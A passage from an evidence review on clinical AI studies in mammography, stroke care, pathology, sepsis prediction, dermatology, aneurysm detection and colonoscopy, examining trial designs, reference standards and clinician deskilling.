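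| AI-STREAM | Assisted a single reader | One radiologist | Same women | 5.7 and 5.0 |

Ciurescu and colleagues pooled three randomised or paired trials and found a detection rate 1.13 times as high with AI, but the interval, 0.83 to 1.55, was too wide to show a benefit. Five non-randomised studies gave a larger and more precise estimate of 1.22 (1.08 to 1.37). They warn that one would expect this pattern if the non-randomised results were biased. The interval for the trials is wide mostly because there were few of them and they used the AI differently, so it does not cancel out MASAI's result. A programme would learn more from the trial whose use of AI is closest to its own plans than from the average.

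### Newer studies in breast screening

Google's mammography AI shows why even a large test on old images may not be enough. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), researchers first tested it on 115,973 past mammograms from the NHS. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, at slightly lower specificity. Both sensitivities are low partly because the 39-month follow-up included many cancers that appeared later. The researchers then ran the software on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the threshold. With the original threshold, a hospital would not have got the performance measured on the old images.

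Pickover (2026), in *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases*, reports that another UK trial, of a system called Mia, found that AI could raise detection by 10.4% compared with human review alone. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a UK study of several workflows, cautions that such improvements depend on the AI tool and how a programme integrates it.

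AI can also select women for a different test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial of women whose mammograms were negative but whom an AI judged to be at high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This strongly supports offering MRI to the women this AI selects. It does not show that the AI selects them better than another method would, such as choosing women with dense breasts, because the trial compared MRI with no MRI.

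A much larger trial, EDITH, is now starting in the UK. It will test whether AI can replace the second reader of mammograms, with a planned 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). With about seven times as many women as MASAI, it could estimate a change in interval cancers much more precisely. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

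### Beating current practice without beating the AI

In most of the reader studies described earlier, clinicians with AI did worse than a strong AI alone, yet in MASAI radiologists with AI did better than standard screening. These results are compatible because MASAI compared the team only with standard screening, so its results don't show whether the team did better or worse than the AI would have alone.

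ScreenTrustCAD comes nearest to separating the AI's performance from the team's. Ciurescu and colleagues report that the AI as the only initial reader would have found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, while the AI and one radiologist found 1.04 times as many. But a flag from either one started a consensus discussion, so adding a radiologist could only increase the number of cancers found. Whether the radiologist was worth adding also depends on the extra discussions and false alarms. The "AI alone" result relied on radiologists too, because they decided which of its flags to act on.

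A trial also tests safeguards that most reader studies leave out. In MASAI, a second radiologist checked the high-risk examinations, and a consensus meeting could overturn a doubtful recall. A radiologist who handles AI advice badly in an experiment may do less damage in a programme with such checks. A programme that adopts the software without them may do worse, so there is no reason to expect it to match MASAI's results.

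### Speed in stroke care

In emergency radiology, AI can improve care without changing anyone's diagnosis. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can often remove it through a catheter (thrombectomy), but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. Software can detect the blockage on a CT scan and alert the whole stroke team at once, before a radiologist has opened the images.

Sánchez describes a randomised trial of such a system at four comprehensive stroke centres, hospitals equipped for the most complex cases. The centres adopted it one at a time, in random order, so the researchers could compare each centre's results before and after the change while allowing for general trends over time. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, treatment began about 11 minutes sooner with the system.

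The system combined automatic detection with secure group messaging, and the trial could not separate their effects. Some of the 11 minutes saved may have come from putting everyone in the same conversation. The software's accuracy also matters differently here than in screening, because a patient whose blockage it misses stays in the ordinary queue, where a radiologist will still read the scan, provided that nobody takes the missing alert as a sign that the scan is clear. The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a change in treatment times but not in patients' recovery, so it remains unknown whether the time saved left fewer patients disabled.

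## Prospective studies in pathology

No pathology study approaches MASAI in size, but missed findings can be checked for sooner in pathology than in breast screening. A laboratory can apply a special stain to the tissue and often find out within a day what a pathologist missed, whereas a screening programme waits two years for interval cancers to show what its radiologists missed.

### What special staining adds

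A pathologist reads a biopsy by examining thin slices of tissue, normally stained with haematoxylin and eosin, two dyes that show the shapes of cells. Many laboratories now scan the slides, so software can analyse the same images. The pathologist decides whether there is cancer and, if it is prostate cancer, assigns it a grade group from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most aggressive. Other specialists use the pathologist's report to decide which treatments to offer.

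For doubtful slides, pathologists use a special stain called immunohistochemistry, in which antibodies with a coloured label attach to particular proteins. It takes time and, according to UMC Utrecht, a Dutch university hospital, costs about €25 per slice. *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies* describes an audit in which cases with this staining took 33.4 minutes to diagnose, compared with 17.9 minutes for other cases, though the stained cases were presumably harder to begin with.

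In its two AI trials, the Utrecht laboratory stained every specimen in which the pathologist had found no cancer. This protected patients if the pathologist or the AI missed something, and it let the researchers count the misses. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step* points out that such a reference standard exists for finding tumours but not for grading them. In the breast trial, the laboratory did not stain specimens to confirm cancers the pathologist had already reported, so the researchers could not count false positives.

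### CONFIDENT-B: lymph nodes in breast cancer

The first Utrecht trial concerned sentinel nodes, the lymph nodes that a breast tumour drains into first. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (Van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports on 190 specimens from 182 patients. The laboratory switched every two weeks between reading with and without Visiopharm software, which outlines suspicious cells in red, orange or yellow, from most to least likely to be cancer. Assignment was not random, but frequent switching keeps gradual changes in the laboratory from favouring either group.

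The table gives the number of specimens whose metastases the pathologist, or the AI alone, found on the ordinary slides.

| Largest deposit | Pathologist with AI | AI alone, same specimens | Pathologist without AI | AI alone, same specimens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Isolated tumour cells | 3 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Micrometastasis | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Macrometastasis | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
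| All | 15 of 25 | 18 of 25 | 19 of 34 | 30 of 34 |

The trial's main outcome was how often pathologists needed the special stain to find a metastasis. They needed it in 10 of 25 cases with AI and 15 of 34 without, a relative risk of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.65), which shows no clear benefit. The published relative risk of 0.68 (0.35 to 0.88) comes from a model that adjusts for metastasis size.

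The adjustment is reasonable, because small deposits are harder to see and the AI group happened to have more of them. If each group had matched the size mix of all 59 cases, pathologists would have found about 70% of metastases with AI and 47% without. But the result depends on the adjustment, and van Dooijeweert and colleagues had not expected the imbalance. The difference was not statistically significant for any single size of metastasis.

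Van Dooijeweert and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose by up to 30 points, from 50% to 80% for micrometastases. A metastasis that needs the special stain is one that the pathologist missed on the ordinary slides, so the gain in sensitivity and the reduction in special stains come from the same count and are not separate evidence of a benefit.

The AI alone marked more metastases than the assisted pathologists found, but the scoring method favoured it. An outline of any colour counted as a detection, and the software drew about ten per slide, including many around blood vessels, nerves and other harmless structures. The trial did not measure how many healthy patients the AI would have misdiagnosed if nobody had checked those outlines.

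Pathologists with AI missed two micrometastases that the special stain revealed. In one, the software had outlined the tumour cells in yellow and orange, but the pathologist overlooked them. The other lay in tissue damaged by heat during surgery, where neither the pathologist nor the AI could detect it.

These two cases matter because van Dooijeweert and colleagues go on to propose that laboratories stop staining apparently clear nodes unless the patient had treatment, such as chemotherapy, before surgery. They estimate that this would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, compared with €1,500 to €3,500 if the laboratory keeps staining every apparently clear node. Their argument relies heavily on the AI alone having found 23 of 24 micrometastases. Pathologists using the AI found only 8 of 10, and a micrometastasis usually changes treatment. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues suggest that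 pathologists might look harder if no stain were coming, but the trial did not test this.

The same uncertainty affects the time saved. Pathologists spent 3 minutes 41 seconds on a specimen's ordinary slides with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it, but they might have read more slowly if they had not had the stain to catch their mistakes. A researcher timed only 27 specimens with a stopwatch, and the same pathologist read 23 of them.

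### CONFIDENT-P: prostate biopsies

Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025) report the companion trial of 82 patients, 64 of whom had prostate cancer, in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*. The relative risk of special staining per detected cancer was 0.55 (0.39 to 0.72) by patient and 0.41 (0.29 to 0.52) by slide. Pathologists were confident or highly confident in 80% of their diagnoses with AI and 56% without. They took a median of 139 seconds per slide with AI and 112 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

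The saving looks larger than in the breast trial, but the two groups followed different staining rules. According to ISRCTN's *Using artificial intelligence to help doctors and scientists in the lab* (2023), the trial's public registry entry, the laboratory routinely stained every prostate biopsy in the control group, but in the AI group it stained only slides that looked benign or that the pathologist was unsure about. Pathologists working without AI under that second rule would also have ordered fewer stains, so the trial cannot show how much of the saving came from the software. The entry also lists Paige, the software's maker, as a funder.

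### Articulate Pro: three English hospitals

A larger study of Paige's software followed specialist pathologists in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol, beginning in June 2022. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, call the hospitals A, B and C without revealing which is which. The software flags suspicious slides, marks the most suspicious spot and proposes a grade. The study, Articulate Pro, covered 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them read with AI, in four phases:

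| Phase | How pathologists worked | Cases |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Without AI | 564 |
| 2 | Pilot of phase 3 | 59 |
| 3 | Locked their diagnosis, then saw the AI's output | 386 |
| 4 | Could see the AI's output from the start | 604 |

In phase 3, pathologists completed all their usual work, including any special stains and second opinions, and entered a diagnosis that was then locked in the study's records. Then they opened the AI's output. If it differed from their diagnosis in a way that the study's rules counted as important, they had to order a stain or consult another pathologist before issuing the report.

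The final report differed from the locked diagnosis in 21 of 386 cases (5.4%). Nineteen changes were to the grade. The other two changed a benign diagnosis, one to low-grade cancer and one to a suspicious but inconclusive finding. Panels of specialists judged that five of the 21 changes could have affected treatment. One man's cancer moved from grade group 2 to 3, so he was not offered monitoring without immediate treatment and had his prostate removed.

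In phase 3 of Articulate Pro, the AI check added one definite cancer to a total of 293, a much smaller effect than an earlier test of the same product suggested. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* cites that test, in which 18 pathologists read 610 biopsies and AI raised their sensitivity from 88.7% to 96.6%, removing about 70% of their missed cancers. The Articulate Pro pathologists were specialists who had already used stains and colleagues' opinions to resolve uncertain cases, which left little for the AI to find. Browning and colleagues expect a larger effect among non-specialists.

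### What a locked first opinion measures

A study can show which diagnoses an AI changed if pathologists lock in a first opinion before seeing the AI's output and then record a final diagnosis. Comparing hospitals' results before and after they install an AI cannot show this. The locked first opinion also stops pathologists from later believing that they would have reached the final answer anyway.

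But in Articulate Pro the second answer followed both the AI's output and, often, a second pathologist's review. Browning and colleagues list the grades at each step for the 19 cases in which the grade changed. The final grade matched the second pathologist's in 18 of them and the AI's in nine. In two cases the AI proposed a higher grade than the first pathologist, and the final grade was lower. The AI therefore contributed to many of these changes mainly by prompting a second opinion. Second opinions on randomly chosen cases would also have changed some reports, because pathologists often disagree about grades, but the study did not include this comparison.

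The first opinion was also not fully independent of the AI. In the case that went from benign to low-grade cancer, the pathologist had already noticed the tiny suspicious area. They thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a special stain, but held off because they expected the AI to flag the area and so justify the stain. The AI did flag it, and the stain led to the diagnosis of cancer. Browning and colleagues report that the pathologist would have ordered the stain if no AI check had been coming. The study counts this as a diagnosis changed by AI, and as one of the five changes that could have affected treatment, although the AI may have added nothing.

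Knowing that a check is coming could also make pathologists more careful. At hospital A, they called 9.2% of cases suspicious but inconclusive in phase 3, compared with 6.0% in phase 1 and 3.9% in phase 4. Browning and colleagues suggest that the pathologists may have been overthinking cases to avoid missing anything the AI would find, although the variation could be random. The FDA's remedy for reader studies, withholding the AI on some randomly chosen cases, might help here too.

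The method is too slow for routine use. Pathologists have to finish each case, record it in detail, open the AI's output and resolve any important disagreement. They had to take this last step in 142 of the 386 cases, or nearly seven for each report that changed. Hospital C completed only 11 cases before the extra work forced it to stop, and Browning and colleagues moved those cases to the pilot. The phase 3 results therefore come from two hospitals that could spare the time. A laboratory could still use the method for a few weeks when it installs new software, or on a small sample of cases afterwards.

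### Fewer stains and faster reports

To measure the effect on workload, Browning and colleagues compared phase 4 with phase 1:

| Hospital | Cases with special staining, without AI | Cases with special staining, with AI | Change in average turnaround (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 38.9% | 24.1% | −30.1 hours (−40.7 to −19.5) |
| B | 25.7% | 14.0% | +6.4 hours (−7.8 to 20.6) |
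| C | 40.0% | 20.7% | −28.9 hours (−61.1 to 3.4) |

Adjusted for the mix of diagnoses, the odds ratios for staining were 0.50, 0.43 and 0.33. These figures make the reduction look larger than it was, because odds fall faster than percentages. At hospital A, the odds halved but the share of cases with staining fell by 38%.

Turnaround time, from a specimen's arrival to the final report, clearly improved only at hospital A, which had connected the AI directly to its laboratory records. At hospital B, a second pathologist reports every case in time for a scheduled meeting, so a faster first reading may not have made the final report any earlier.

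Other changes may have contributed to these results. At hospital C, only two of the four pathologists in phase 4 had taken part in phase 1. Pathologists may also have ordered fewer stains because they knew researchers were tracking them. Still, staining fell at all three hospitals, which makes a purely local cause less likely. *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* also describes a drop in staining of about one-third after a laboratory introduced AI for prostate biopsies. Turnaround time there got worse at first and later improved by about nine hours.

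It is harder to establish whether the missing stains were unnecessary. The Utrecht researchers still stained every apparently clear specimen, so they would have discovered any cancer that the AI had led a pathologist to overlook. In phase 4 of Articulate Pro, a pathologist reassured by the AI could report a cancerous biopsy as benign without a stain, and nobody would have discovered the mistake. The share of cases diagnosed as cancer did not fall at any of the three hospitals, so pathologists are unlikely to have missed many cancers, but a few misses would not show up in these figures.

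### An answer key that includes the AI

Browning and colleagues also scored the AI alone, using the final report as the reference standard. In phase 4, its sensitivity for cancer or suspicious findings was 99% at hospital A, 100% at B and 95% at C. But the pathologists had seen the AI's output before writing those reports. A cancer that both the AI and the pathologist missed therefore counted as a correct negative, and a false alarm that the pathologist accepted counted as a correct positive. Both errors inflate the AI's measured accuracy and hide the cases in which human review failed.

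In phase 3, when pathologists committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI result, the AI failed to flag two cancers that they had diagnosed. In phase 4, it flagged every cancer in the final reports. The numbers are small, so the difference could be chance, but the same pattern would also appear if pathologists who saw a negative AI result overlooked the cancer too.

False alarms differed more between phases, with the AI at hospital A flagging 16 of 39 benign cases in phase 3 and 7 of 67 in phase 4. Browning and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small number of benign cases, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Pathologists may have agreed with the AI more readily when they saw its flags from the start. They may also have been unusually cautious in phase 3, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

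No stain can settle disagreements about a cancer's grade. The AI and the unassisted pathologist gave the same grade group in 117 of 183 cancers at hospital A and 50 of 98 at hospital B. Since Browning and colleagues did not convene an expert panel or follow patients' outcomes, the 19 changed grades may not all be improvements.

### What the pathologists thought

Eight of the 11 pathologists answered the final survey. All eight said they would use the AI if they had it, seven of them for every case. They found it most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis when it flagged nothing, and all eight agreed that it did not generally miss suspicious areas. Yet in phase 3, 11 of the 54 cases without a flag ended with a diagnosis of cancer or a suspicious finding. Nine of those 11 were suspicious but inconclusive findings, which the software's makers did not train it to identify separately. Browning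 and colleagues warn that over-reliance on the AI could let suspicious areas it doesn't flag go unnoticed, and advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue.

Users' impressions were also unreliable about special stains. Only one of the eight thought AI might reduce requests for them, although requests had fallen substantially at every hospital. Three worried that AI might influence their grading, and three did not.

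Browning and colleagues disclose that one co-author works for Paige and another did at the time of the study. The company helped to design the study and write the paper but did not analyse the data. A maker has little influence over the number of stains a laboratory uses, but more over what a study measures and how it describes the results. The paper concludes that the AI can improve diagnostic accuracy, and Oxford University Hospitals' *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presents the results as evidence of safety. The evidence for both claims is weaker than the evidence for reduced staining, because the study had no independent check on the final diagnoses.

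### Randomised trials

No trial in tissue pathology that randomly assigned patients' specimens to diagnosis with or without AI appears to have published results by December 2026. Some papers describe reader studies as randomised trials. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a "crossover randomized controlled trial" in which eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart, but the researchers randomised only the order of the two readings, as in the laryngeal biopsy study. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) used a similar design, also with eight pathologists, and balanced the types of case instead of keeping their usual frequencies.

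Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou, China, is running or planning several trials. *AI-Assisted Pathologist Performance Improvement* will compare pathologists with and without AI in diagnosing stomach cancer. It has a target of 1,000 participants, and the hospital expects the main results in 2027. *AI Models in Clinical Pathology Diagnosis*, with a target of 2,060, had not begun recruiting as of February 2026.

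A third trial at the hospital could test for complementarity. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that tracks clinical trials, the researchers will randomly divide slides among the AI alone, pathologists alone and pathologists with AI. They plan to finish in 2028. The main outcome is AUC, so the trial may show which arrangement diagnoses most accurately but not whether patients receive better treatment.

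## What happened in routine use, including loss of skill

American radiologists began reading mammograms with computer-aided detection (CAD) software in 1998, more than 20 years before MASAI. CAD was in use across most of the country before researchers measured its effect on large numbers of ordinary patients. When they did, they found no gain in accuracy.

### Computer-aided detection in American mammography

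Computer-aided detection (CAD) marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist decided whether each one needed further tests. CAD spread quickly once insurers paid for it (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). In 2001, radiologists used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

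Many of the early favourable studies tested only whether the software could mark cancers on selected images. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* also tested radiologists. Nineteen of them read 120 old mammograms, 31 of which came from women whose cancers had appeared after a negative screening. With CAD, the radiologists identified 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%, but also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%.

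That may look like a fair trade in a set where a quarter of the women have cancer. Among 10,000 women in ordinary screening, 50 of them with cancer, the same changes would mean about five more cancers found and 700 more false alarms, or 140 false alarms for each extra cancer. (This is a rough guide, because the cancers in the test were unusually hard to see.)

The first large study of ordinary practice produced a similar ratio. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that Joshua Fenton and colleagues analysed the mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities installed CAD during that time. They estimated that for every additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, 156 healthy women were recalled and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy.

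The table shows results from before and after the seven facilities installed CAD, and from the larger study that Lehman and colleagues published eight years later.

| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
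| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, the fall in specificity could not be due to chance, but the rise in sensitivity could, since only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer.

Other researchers disputed the result. A radiologist named Gromet found that CAD helped a single reader detect more cancers with only a small increase in recalls (AuntMinnie, *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*). In England, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) ran a randomised trial with 31,057 women, reported in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*. One reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers and two readers without it found 87.7%, though CAD led to slightly more recalls. The trial did not include a single reader without CAD, the usual alternative in the United States.

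Fenton's study also covered film mammograms and radiologists who were new to the software. Lehman and colleagues therefore studied only digital mammograms, using 625,625 that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists in this period no longer recalled more women when they used CAD, but they did not find more cancers either. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

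The most worrying result is that 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill between radiologists, but the women whose mammograms they read with CAD may have had cancers that were harder to see.

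### Why CAD did not help, and what has changed

The number of false marks is one likely reason. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and Lehman and colleagues calculate that it would also put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's images. A radiologist who is used to dismissing false marks can easily dismiss a mark on a real cancer too.

Radiologists may also have trusted the areas CAD left unmarked too much. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. Taib and colleagues later found the same kind of omission error with modern software. Some of the cancers CAD helped find may also not have needed treatment. In Lehman's data, radiologists using CAD found more in situ cancers (1.2 per 1,000 examinations, compared with 0.9 without it) but no more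 invasive ones.

Older CAD programs looked for patterns that their designers had specified, such as clusters of bright specks. Current systems learn from large collections of mammograms and usually score the whole examination as well as marking spots. A screening programme can use the score to decide how many radiologists read an examination, as MASAI did. The newer systems can also produce far fewer alerts. The "safety net" in the German PRAIM study led to about one cancer diagnosis for every 11 alerts.

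These differences are good reasons not to assume that current AI will fail as CAD did. But PRAIM also found that detection of in situ cancers rose much more than detection of invasive ones, and readers can still overlook what better software leaves unmarked.

### A sepsis alarm that did worse in the field

CAD disappointed as an aid to radiologists, but in other cases the software itself performs worse in a hospital than its maker reported. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, developed a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

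The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. Epic also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians notice, at about the time they notice it. The Michigan researchers used a stricter definition and did not count warnings that came after a clinician had intervened, because those warnings are too late to help.

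The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients developed sepsis. That is about two correct alerts per 100 hospitalisations. Since seven in 100 involved sepsis, the model must have missed roughly two-thirds of cases.

This study tested the software alone, on real patients. It does not show how well the hospital's staff recognised sepsis with the model's help, and they may have caught most of the cases it missed. They also had to deal with its false alarms, and someone who checks eight patients to find one with sepsis may start to check less carefully.

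Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it is a different type of model, uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis and is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2026 study of 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This was a large improvement over the first version, but most alerts were still false and results varied widely between institutions.

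Even the improved AUC depends on how researchers calculate it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, also from 2026, reports an AUC of 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction for the second version. Because the model updates its score throughout a patient's stay, a per-patient analysis can use each patient's highest score to test whether those with sepsis peaked higher than the others. A nurse has to decide whether to act on one score at a time, which is closer to what the per-prediction AUC measures.

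### Skin cancer AI in an NHS clinic

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) follows the first 1,230 suspicious skin lesions that an AI called DERM assessed at a hospital department in north-west England. General practitioners had referred the patients urgently for possible cancer. If DERM recommended discharging a patient, a dermatologist checked the images first. Otherwise, the patient went to a clinic, where a dermatologist examined the lesion in person and could see DERM's suggested diagnosis.

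The main comparison covers 353 lesions that had a biopsy:

| | DERM | Dermatologist |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity for cancer | 95.3% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 21% | 61% |
| Positive predictive value | 46.5% | 62.1% |

These rates imply that about 148 of the lesions were cancers. DERM classed seven of them as something else, and the dermatologists listed another diagnosis first for 17. The dermatologists were still suspicious enough of those 17 to order biopsies, so they did not miss the cancers in practice. Their score counts only the first diagnosis on the request form.

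The specificities are also hard to interpret. Lesions that looked harmless to everyone were not biopsied, so they are missing from the table, which makes both figures lower than they would be among all patients. The dermatologists had also seen DERM's suggestion, so their figures are for clinicians assisted by AI, and nobody recorded what they would have decided without it.

In a further comparison of 318 biopsied lesions, DERM gave the correct exact diagnosis in 28.6% of cases and the dermatologists in 61.6%. Much of this gap may result from deliberate caution. Earnshaw and colleagues explain that a system designed to avoid missing cancer may label a lesion a melanoma when it is probably a harmless mole. This caution is sensible when deciding who should come to the clinic, but a dermatologist who reads "melanoma" may not realise how cautious the label is. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest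 showing only a broad category, such as "malignant" or "benign", so that a wrong diagnosis influences the dermatologist less.

The department saved work because 274 of the 1,230 lesions never needed an in-person appointment. But in 208 cases, the image was unsuitable for DERM and a dermatologist had to review it.

A dermatologist remotely reviewed the other 311 lesions, discharging 231 and calling patients in for 80. Four of those 80 were cancers that DERM had classed as benign (one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas). Without the review, DERM would have discharged these patients. We can't calculate a catch rate from these figures because the 231 discharged lesions were not biopsied, and some may also have been cancers.

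### Aneurysms that radiologists had not reported

Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports a more favourable field study from Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. Researchers ran Aidoc's AI software on 3,856 CT scans of the brain's blood vessels while radiologists read the same scans as usual. The AI found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists had not reported, which the researchers describe as a 39% increase in detection.

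O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection*, adds that the radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the AI had missed. The published sensitivities, 84.6% for the AI and 71.8% for the radiologists, then make it possible to work out the rest:

| | Radiologist reported it | Radiologist did not report it |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI flagged it | 110 | 55 |
| AI did not flag it | 30 | Not counted |

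The two sensitivities are 165/195 and 140/195. The total of 195 excludes aneurysms that both the AI and the radiologist missed, so the true sensitivities are probably lower.

The radiologists and the AI made different mistakes, which is what a successful team needs. But the radiologists did not see the AI's output, so the 39% is the most they could have gained from it. To gain that much, they would have had to accept all 55 correct flags and still find the 30 aneurysms that the AI had left unmarked. They would also have had to reject the AI's 46 wrong flags to avoid extra false alarms. If they had accepted only 33 of the 55 correct flags, and overlooked ten of the 30 aneurysms because the AI had not marked them, they would have found 163 aneurysms instead of 140, an increase of 16%.

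The study's lead author, Shlomit Stein, said the result suggested that "radiologists using AI will outperform those who do not". That is plausible, but the study could not test it because no radiologist in it used the AI. The value of the AI's flags also differed between inpatients and outpatients. Among inpatients, the AI found 18 additional aneurysms and raised seven false alarms. Among outpatients, it found four additional aneurysms and raised more than four false alarms. Finding more aneurysms does not always benefit patients, since many small ones never burst.

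### Colonoscopy before and after AI

None of these field studies checked whether working with AI had changed how well clinicians worked without it. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) guides a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. AI software draws a box around possible growths in the video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

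Randomised trials show that AI raises this rate while it is in use. Sánchez describes two such trials. In the trial by Repici and colleagues, with 685 patients, the rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, with 1,058 patients, it was 29.1% with AI and 20.3% without it. Most of the gain in the Repici trial came from growths smaller than 10 mm. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed bowel cancer.

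*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined what happened when 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres worked with the AI off. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether the endoscopist used it.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
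|---|---|---:|---:|
| Three months before introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study is famous for this result, which on its face is evidence of deskilling, a decline in unaided performance after a period of working with AI.

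The last row makes AI's effect harder to judge. After AI was introduced, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with it and 22.4% without it, but even with AI they did no better than they had on their own a few months earlier. If deskilling caused the whole decline in their unaided detection rate, using AI made up for only about half of it, and a trial that began after the introduction would have shown a gain despite the net loss.

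The same row also supports a different explanation. AI added 9 to 14 points in the two randomised trials, so one might have expected a rate of 37% to 42% with AI in Poland if nothing else had changed. The rate of 25.3% suggests that the AI was less effective there, or that something lowered detection both with and without AI. The numbers are too small to say much more. By the usual formula, the differences between 25.3% and both 28.4% and 22.4% could be due to chance.

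### Objections to the Polish study

A heavier workload may have affected all days. The endoscopists performed 795 of the colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, an increase of 74%. If they had less time for each patient, they could have missed more adenomas without losing any skill.

The patients may also have changed. Adenomas are more common in older people, men, and people examined because of a suspicious stool test. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but that adjustment cannot remove differences they did not measure.

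A control group would have helped with both problems. If the rate had held steady over the same six months at similar centres that had not introduced AI, the season, the workload or the patients would be much less likely explanations. The three-month periods were also too short to show whether the decline continues, levels off or disappears as endoscopists get used to switching between working with and without AI.

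The study drew published correspondence, including a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) under the same title. Sánchez, whose literature searches ran until August 2026, still cites the study as a single before-and-after study and concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is. Sánchez did not aim to find every study, so someone may have repeated it. The objections show that a busier clinic could have produced the same numbers, but they do not rule out deskilling in Poland.

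### Lost skill or less effort

If the decline was real and AI caused it, the endoscopists may have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they may have kept that ability but searched less carefully because they were used to a box appearing when something needed attention. Both count as deskilling and harm the patient in the same way, but doctors who have lost the skill need practice, while those who are searching less carefully may need only a reminder that the software is off.

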